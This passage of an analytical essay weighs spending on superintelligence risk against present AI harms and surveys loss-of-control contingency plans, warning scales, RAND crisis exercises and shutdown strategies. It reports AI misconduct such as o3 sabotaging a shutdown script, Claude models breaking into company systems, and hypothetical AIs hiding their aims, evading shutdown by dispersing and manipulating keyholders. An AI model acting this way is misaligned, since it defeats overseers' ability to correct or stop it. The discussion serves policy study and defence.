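But a measure that helps with ordinary accidents may do nothing against a superintelligence. The table assumes that plans and security remove a fifth of the risk however large it is. If the risk is high because an AI could hide its aims until nobody could stop it, an emergency plan might remove almost none of it. The government would have lost only 1 unit, but it might wrongly believe it was protected. Some measures could even do harm. An emergency system for shutting down data centres would help against an escaped AI, but would also give hackers a way to shut down hospitals and banks that depend on those centres.

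## What planning is worth, and what it displaces

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each give up $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and officials in the United States use a figure of about $10 million to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The same figure gives a rough idea of how much planning for superintelligence is worth, but it can't be used to determine whether the planning takes money and attention away from addressing the harm AI already does.

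### Jones's sum and his model

Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this price to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with a simple calculation. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next 20 years, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP every year. The calculation counts only people alive today.

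Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly through lost economic activity. He adds that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 percent was the right amount.

The simple sum prices the removal of the whole risk, but real spending might remove only a little of it. Jones therefore built a model in which people divide their income between ordinary consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. They should keep adding to the safety budget until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. At that point

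*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

For a cautious case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by only a hundredth of a percent of its size:

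0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In a July 2025 talk, Jones reached the same 1.8 percent with a risk ten times smaller and spending ten times as effective.

The full model's baseline assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. It also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. If the initial risk is half as large, it is 8.3 percent.

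Jones also ran the model 10 million times, varying assumptions such as the risk (from 0 to 2 percent) and the removable share of it (from none to all). Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 percent of them, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The baseline optimum falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

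Later versions keep these results but state them more carefully. In the January 2025 draft, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least 1.8 percent, but by March he had changed this to "could be optimal". In the published chapter, he still holds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, repeats the average of about 8 percent and the result of zero in about a third of runs. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) repeated the simple calculation and added that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion, was easy to justify.

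### A check on the baseline

The 15.8 percent figure conflicts with Jones's own simple calculation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP, or roughly $134,000 a person. By the simple calculation, removing the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000 a person. This spending removes a third of the risk, which is worth about $33,000 a person.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The March 2025 draft measures the value of life in years of consumption and weighs it against one year of safety spending, although the spending lasts ten years. Correcting this lowers the baseline optimum to zero. In an August 2025 talk, Jones summarised the baseline assumption about effectiveness as a year's GDP lowering the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. That reduction is worth $25,000 a person but would cost $85,000 a person, so this assumption also leads to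 an optimum of zero.

Spending in the cautious case also falls, from 1.8 percent of GDP a year to about 0.2 percent, which is still more than $50 billion a year. If spending a year's GDP could remove 99 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the optimum under the corrected baseline would be about 2 percent of GDP.

So the model doesn't show that a country should spend a sixth of its income on AI safety. The simple calculation is enough to support Jones's more modest claim that a 1 percent risk of everyone dying would justify spending large amounts if the spending reduced that risk.

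### What the money would have to achieve

Nobody knows how much risk a dollar removes. Jones lists the evidence on this among his open questions, and says the simple sum is incomplete without it. But the sum can be turned round to find how much a programme would have to achieve to be worth its cost. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. Ignoring other countries and any discount for the future gives these thresholds:

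| Total spending | Reduction in the chance of extinction that would repay it |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 3.3 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 330,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 33,000 |
| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP for ten years) | about 1 in 1,100 |

If the risk is 1 percent, a $100 billion programme has to remove about a three-hundredth of it to be worth the money. That seems achievable, but nobody has measured how much such a programme would reduce the risk. Under Jones's baseline assumption, $100 billion would buy safety worth less than $40 billion. He can call the sum easy to justify only if the first $100 billion does more good per dollar than the baseline assumes. It might, because a small field can start with its best projects.

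Researchers can measure some intermediate results. Anthropic, for example, could publish what it cost to reduce the rate of severely harmful actions in its simulated security exercise from about 80 to about 30 percent. Estimating how much that reduction changes the chance of extinction would still take guesswork, and if safety research speeds up the race to build stronger systems, as Nielsen fears, the work could raise that chance.

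The price of a life also leaves out part of what is at stake. It comes from choices about small risks to one person at a time, while everyone else lives on. It puts no value on freedom, so it doesn't measure what would be lost if people survived under a machine's control. On the other hand, Jones's 1 percent includes people who use AI to make a deadly virus, so only part of the money would go towards preventing Bostrom's scenario.

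People may be unwilling to pay to prevent extinction even when a cost-benefit calculation favours it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that a risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because it lowers the value of anything they do for the future, including preventing extinction. At Jones's level of risk, the effect is small, since a 1 percent chance that humanity will die out anyway lowers the value of an investment in the future by about 1 percent. The effect is much larger for people who think extinction is nearly certain, and they may see little point in paying for anything that takes years to work.

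### A shopping list instead of a formula

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the same price of a life but start from a list of spending proposals. They want the American government to spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They assume that together these measures would lower the probability of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points this decade.

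The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of a life, $7 million, and discount the total at 7 percent a year for ten years because the benefit comes later than the cost. That leaves a benefit of $646 billion, compared with a cost of $400 billion. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

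"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, rejects the argument that governments should act mainly for the sake of future generations. Following that argument would require enormous sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept them. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much.

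Their weak point is the same as Jones's. To defend the 0.1 points, they ask the reader to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They find this plausible but have no measurement to support it. The package would break even at about 0.06 points, so they have some room for error.

Of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley list, some $300 billion is for defences against pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety research and governance. The pandemic measures would be worth buying even if nobody feared extinction. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost each year. AI safety has no comparable record of past disasters.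 By Shulman and Thornley's conservative method, the $10 billion would have to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000 to be worth spending.

Jones's approach gives a budget of 1 percent of GDP, or about $310 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's list of AI measures costs about $1 billion a year. The list is the better guide for a government because officials can ask what each item would do and drop the ones that don't work, which they can't do with a percentage of GDP.

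### What people spend now

Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Figures for individual donors support him, at least by his own standard. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, gave away $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The AI funding is less than a ten-thousandth of Jones's 1 percent.

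Other donors are larger. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026. These sums may overlap and may include money for other causes. They also leave out spending by governments and by the AI companies' own safety teams. Even $1 billion a year would be only about 1/300 of Jones's 1 percent, though it would match the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's list.

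Money may soon matter less to AI safety than finding good ways to spend it. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, describes a possible "funding shock" and quotes an estimate that new philanthropy could support spending of $37 billion to $100 billion a year across many causes. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but a field used to grants of a few million dollars would struggle to spend even a small share well, so the benefit of each extra dollar could fall quickly.

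### The charge of distraction

Critics of AI safety worry instead that, as the field grows, talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming, for example through biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the focus on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, sees this focus as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies.

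The 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings AI companies more investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) answered a public statement in which AI scientists and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It argued that a priority must be urgent as well as important, and that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres. This is a fair challenge to the executives. But how soon people should begin preparing also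 depends on how long preparation takes, so a treaty that needs five years of negotiation is urgent if the danger is six years away.

El Louadi (2025) gives a more recent version in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that fear of superintelligence diverts money to rules nobody can design before the machine exists, helps large companies present themselves as the only competent guardians, and leads the public to tolerate present harms. El Louadi supports this by saying that nobody has yet observed self-improving AI or dangerous misalignment. That point has weakened since November 2025, after METR's findings on the pace of research at Anthropic and the break-ins by Claude models, but the complaint about the power of large companies doesn't depend on it.

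### The argument taken apart

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the charge as a formal argument. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy, and argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer discussion towards future risks.
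- Political leaders concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of existential risk. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down dangers. Companies also respond to present harms. Google, for example, took a Gemini image tool offline after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest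 models.

They conclude that the charge of distraction is largely unsupported, though they allow for some. For example, a regulator worried about bias might put its effort into cleaning up training data, which might do nothing about a machine that seeks power.

Their finding that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown is good evidence against the claim that existential risk has pushed present harms off the agenda, but interest might have grown faster without the competition. Some of their evidence is also dated. California has since passed Senate Bill 53 on catastrophic risks, and the September 2026 accord between President Trump and six AI companies leaves the companies largely to police themselves, which is close to the outcome warned about in *Nature*. The accord doesn't show that talk of superintelligence caused the weak terms, since an administration that disliked regulation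 might have offered them anyway. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so he has an interest in the outcome.

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) answers *Nature* from the theory of risk management. Since a disaster on this scale is safe to ignore only if it is extremely unlikely, the philosopher Huw Price suggests a limit no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. This is a reasonable standard for deciding what to investigate, but a risk at that limit doesn't justify a large budget. At $10 million a life, removing a one-in-10-million risk of death for every American is worth about $330 million, which would pay for a good research programme and displace little other public spending.

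### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to different reading conditions. Some read five news headlines with opening sentences about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about various outcomes, including whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter.

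The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

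In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction argument predicts. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of comparisons, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They repeated the measurement in the third and largest experiment and found no such drop. This one failure to replicate is good evidence that the borderline result was a fluke, though it can't rule out a small effect.

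The experiments cannot show what happens to budgets and laws. A person can give both dangers the highest rating, but a legislature has to divide limited time between them. Five headlines also differ from years of news coverage, and the participants were members of the public, not the officials and donors who allocate money. Hoes herself was cautious, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

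A better test of the budget claim would measure decisions about time and money. Researchers could brief some legislative staff on superintelligence and others on a different topic, then give them all a fixed number of working hours to divide among AI problems. They could also check whether foundations' grants for present harms fell after they started funding work on existential risk, compared with grants from similar foundations that did not start funding it.

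Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaign messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote before warnings about extinction reached a much wider audience in September 2026, so the finding about extinction messages may need rechecking. If it still holds, people who want rules for advanced AI have a practical reason to campaign about present harms as well.

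### Which spending competes

Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article in *TIME*, argued that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. That is true of some work and false of other work:

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against Bostrom's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of AI companies | Can find bias, unsafe advice and privacy failures | Can find signs of deception or resistance to shutdown |
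| Better security for AI models | Makes it harder for criminals to steal them | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Brings hidden harms to light | Brings hidden warning signs to light |
| Removing biased material from training data | Can reduce discrimination | Probably little |
| Support for workers replaced by AI | Direct | None |
| Research on how a superintelligence might deceive its makers | Little for now | Direct |

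The measures in the first three rows are the easiest to defend, because someone who gives Bostrom's scenario no chance can still want them. Even with these measures, the two aims can share an institution more easily than they can share staff. An auditor who can tell whether a bank's software treats applicants fairly may not know how to look for a hidden goal. A regulator that hired only one kind of expert would appear to serve both aims while serving only one.

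For the other rows, what the spending displaces depends on where the money comes from. A donor who gives to AI safety because of the risk of extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic preparedness or malaria nets, and perhaps never to work on biased software. In that case, the donation is more likely to come at the expense of people at risk of malaria than of people treated unfairly by an algorithm. But a government that funds both kinds of AI work from one fixed budget has to choose between them.

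Jones suggests a tax on the chips that AI companies use, with the revenue going to safety research. Each company bears only a small part of the danger it creates for everyone, so it has too little reason to spend on safety. A tax would make the companies pay without taking money from existing programmes. But it could not quickly increase the number of experienced auditors or the time legislators have for AI, so people who worry about present harms would still compete with people who worry about superintelligence for both.

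## What contingency plans exist and what they could do

Plans for floods and epidemics define what counts as an emergency, who must report it and who takes charge. In 2025 hardly any of this was clear for a loss of control over AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and developers did not agree on which abilities make an AI dangerous in this way, or which warning signs to look for. Governments and developers relied mainly on developers' own tests, which few outsiders checked. Anyone could alter openly available models with little supervision. There was also no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

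Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition, regular drills at AI companies and protection for employees who raise an alarm. They also asked governments to consider making companies report incidents. They warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

### Warning signs

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes tracking the danger with a method borrowed from intelligence agencies. Analysts list in advance the behaviour that would point to a threat, then look for documented cases of it. The paper lists seven behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown or correction, taking resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only looked right in training, and drifting away from safe behaviour over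 time.

They report evidence of all seven. In tests by the research group Palisade, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged, in 79 of 100 runs, a script meant to shut it down. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer but did not eliminate it in some models.

The think tank's scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 nobody has observed any of the signs. At level 1 they appear only in research, and at level 2 isolated incidents also occur in products that people use. At level 3 incidents are repeated and follow a consistent pattern. At level 4 they are widespread, with evidence of deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 control has failed and corrective measures no longer work.

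Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world has reached, and the scale leaves room for argument. The Claude models that broke into companies' systems in 2026 were taking part in security tests, which suggests level 1, but the fact that the companies were real suggests level 2. Someone could also argue that malicious software on 15 outside systems was already measurable harm.

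The list is also broad. It includes insecure code from AI programming assistants as a sign of a misdirected goal, though human programmers write insecure code too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, worry that without a workable definition people will raise false alarms over minor events. They call an event a "deviation" if it does limited harm and people can contain it fairly easily, and the Claude break-ins fit that definition. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still end it, and a "strict" one is permanent, as in human extinction.

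A warning scale is useful only if somebody has to act when the level rises. The think tank based its scale partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels, which security staff use in deciding how much protection to provide. The scale does not yet come with comparable instructions.

### What binds and what is voluntary

China has added AI to its general system for handling disasters. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and a national standards committee has applied these four phases to generative AI.

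However, the committee's AI documents are guidance. China's binding rules require developers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release, but these rules mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic abilities and to make companies commit in advance to what they will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

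The main measures in China, Europe and the United States differ greatly in legal force:

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including models that evade control. They have 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, signed in December 2025 | Requires similar plans, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
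| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties | Lists loss of control as a systemic risk. Sets deadlines of two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| China's national emergency plan | Official plan since February 2025 | Puts AI security on the list of dangers that need monitoring and prevention |
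| China's emergency guidelines for generative AI | Guidance, issued in September 2025 | Describe ten kinds of incident, four levels of severity and what to do in each phase |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls, independent audits and board oversight |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill in Congress, introduced in September 2025 | Would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of a loss of control |

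The EU code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. The White House accord has no such law behind it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation later.

The bill in Congress defines loss of control so broadly that it would include any case in which an AI behaves contrary to its instructions. The definition would cover an ordinary software fault as well as a takeover.

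Federal emergency planning is at an early stage. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to bring AI into the government's guidance on responding to incidents. Ten months later, in the workshop presentation *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), two of the officials responsible were still proposing definitions and asking whether existing guidance was sufficient. Their examples of malfunction ranged from false answers to failures in critical infrastructure, but did not include an AI that escapes control. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also found that the Action Plan had left open questions about who has the authority to act.

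Reporting deadlines are the most concrete of these measures, but a company can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models before it found a fourth.

### Rehearsing the first week

RAND has tested how officials might respond once they know something is wrong. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour exercise that they ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players acted as the American president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts.

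At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

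The players could not choose a response until they knew who was responsible for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If the agents had acted alone, the players needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so wrongly blaming China in the first week might have lost them its help in the second.

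Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. But the players did not know which machines were most at risk. They also doubted that the government could shut down particular machines, because it would need the cooperation of the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Players suggested building shutdown switches into the machines, though some raised concerns about security and civil rights.

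The players also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, a communication system that the agents could not have compromised, and a channel to China set up in advance. The United States has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive.

Players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment the country needed for its recovery.

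The exercises are good evidence of what officials would find missing, but they can't show whether the missing tools would work. The scenario was also easier than Bostrom's in one important way, because the agents caused deaths and chaos before they had control, so the government knew it had an emergency. Even so, many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so far. RAND intends to run the scenario again with better tools and prepared plans, which would show whether these change the players' decisions.

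### Containment and recovery

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses after the first week, depending on whether officials face an accident or an opponent. In an accident, AI systems might interact too fast for people to follow and use up electricity or money. For this case, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices plunge. The breakers cut the connections so that people can find the fault before the systems start again.

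An AI that works against people would adapt to their responses. Officials would therefore escalate in steps, from isolating one system to cutting networks and finally shutting off power. They would keep each measure in place until they verified that the threat was gone.

Shutting off power on that scale could deprive billions of people of food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control of its future. He also thinks leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know their people could survive it, so a serious shutdown plan has to include food and medicine.

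Turning everything back on might be just as dangerous. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI has hidden pieces of itself on people's home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when reports suggest the emergency is over. To be nearly certain the AI was gone, people might have to replace computers and network equipment instead of restarting them.

### When the first warning comes too late

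These plans all assume that people notice the problem while they can still act. Gruetzemacher follows the *International AI Safety Report* in dividing losses of control into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible, and he offers response plans only for the first kind. Bostrom's scenario is the second kind, because an AI that carries out a treacherous turn waits until resistance can no longer succeed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly acknowledge that at the highest warning levels, AI may act too fast for people to contain it.

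Reporting deadlines, hotlines, public messages and step-by-step shutdowns are useful if AI systems spread over weeks and make visible mistakes. They would do almost nothing against an AI with a perfect record that already had the means to take over, because the company would have nothing to report and officials would have no reason to use the hotline. They could still help indirectly if weaker systems made clumsy takeover attempts first and people learned from them.

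**Measures that work only as prevention.** Some safeguards need no warning but must be in place beforehand. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the access and permissions its task requires. For example, an AI that schedules maintenance at a power station does not need to be able to turn the station off. This limits the AI whether it is treacherous or careless, and nobody has to know which. But Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to grant wider access as AI becomes more useful, so the limits may not last.

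Alignment research and better security for a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, also have to come before any superintelligence escapes, because they would be of little use afterward.

Gruetzemacher hopes to make a response possible, though still difficult, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. He suggests robots that stop working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permission built into the hardware, and power systems with a physical shutdown that no hacker can bypass. The idea comes partly from RAND work by Vermeer, who led the extinction study, and a colleague. These barriers rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not overcome. The people who hold the keys would remain a weak point, since an AI might persuade or trick them.

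He also thinks barriers could deter an AI from trying to take control, though they might have to be very strong. In the earlier example, the machine that calculates pi does better by cooperating only if its chance of taking control is below 1 percent, so cutting that chance from 90 to 45 percent would not deter it. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI expecting its makers to replace it soon might take a large risk anyway.

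**Measures that help in neither case.** A plan to shut off the power grid is worthless if no leader would dare to use it, and so is a warning level that obliges nobody to act. A single safety test before release adds little in a gradual crisis, because a system's behaviour can change once people are using it. A system skilled at deception would also pass the test. The working group behind the warning scale therefore wants monitoring to continue after release.

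A harder exercise could test whether officials would act on a weak warning. It would begin before any attack, with a profitable AI that has always behaved well and one strange entry in its activity log. The players would have to decide whether to switch the AI off, knowing that doing so would probably be a mistake. If hardly any of them switched it off, shutdown plans would offer little protection against an AI that behaved well until it attacked, however good the shutdown equipment was.

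### Anthropic's delay

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement of 30 November. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

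The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the postponement. The estimate also doesn't measure what Anthropic achieves in those six weeks. If better security stopped a single theft or escape, that could matter more than the date dangerous AI arrives.

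Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic did this throughout the coming period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and be able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group expects this to delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

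Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether to pause AI research. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and that let the government block dangerous training or releases. Lifland supports those laws but also wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China will last.

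Anthropic's delay resembles the pause Bostrom most favours, but it comes before the main training begins instead of after the system exists. This gives researchers less to study but avoids the danger of keeping a finished system that might escape.

### Resilience as common ground

People who reject Bostrom's scenario have other reasons to prepare for AI that goes wrong. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that much strategic thinking about AI has focused on extinction and abundance, although many possible futures lie between them. He draws on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Companies are now adding fast-acting AI agents to such systems. In a survey of firms that already use AI, only one in five said they had a mature way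 to govern these agents.

Jackson thinks resilience could also give a country a competitive advantage. The first country to develop advanced AI might lose much of the benefit to accidents, and a country that adopted it later but managed the risks better could pull ahead. CNAS also wants AI to progress, and argues that a disaster could provoke a reaction like the one that held back nuclear power for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. CNAS recommends contingency plans, regular exercises with AI companies and a review after each serious incident.

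Neither argument requires anyone to believe in a hostile superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, and their proposal to limit what AI systems can do is close to the advice of Stix and colleagues. Both sides could therefore support narrow permissions, incident reports, drills, manual controls, and backups for power, water and payments. For example, a hospital that can work for a week without its computer network is safer in an outage, whether criminals, a faulty update or a rogue AI caused it.

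The two sides would probably disagree about how much resilience to buy. Jackson's examples of damaging incidents cost from millions to billions of dollars and fall well short of a national catastrophe. Someone preparing for those might reasonably stop at a few days of backup supplies. Gruetzemacher's plan could require whole countries to live without networks or power for much longer, and only someone who takes an AI takeover seriously would pay to prepare for that.

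The two sides may also disagree about using AI as a defence. In each of the RAND exercises, some players wanted to use AI to protect against further attacks, an obvious step for someone who sees AI as a tool that people control. Gruetzemacher discusses Vermeer's idea of a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down a rogue one, but thinks it would probably need as much freedom as the system it was chasing. People who fear Bostrom's scenario would then have to trust a second powerful AI to stop the first.
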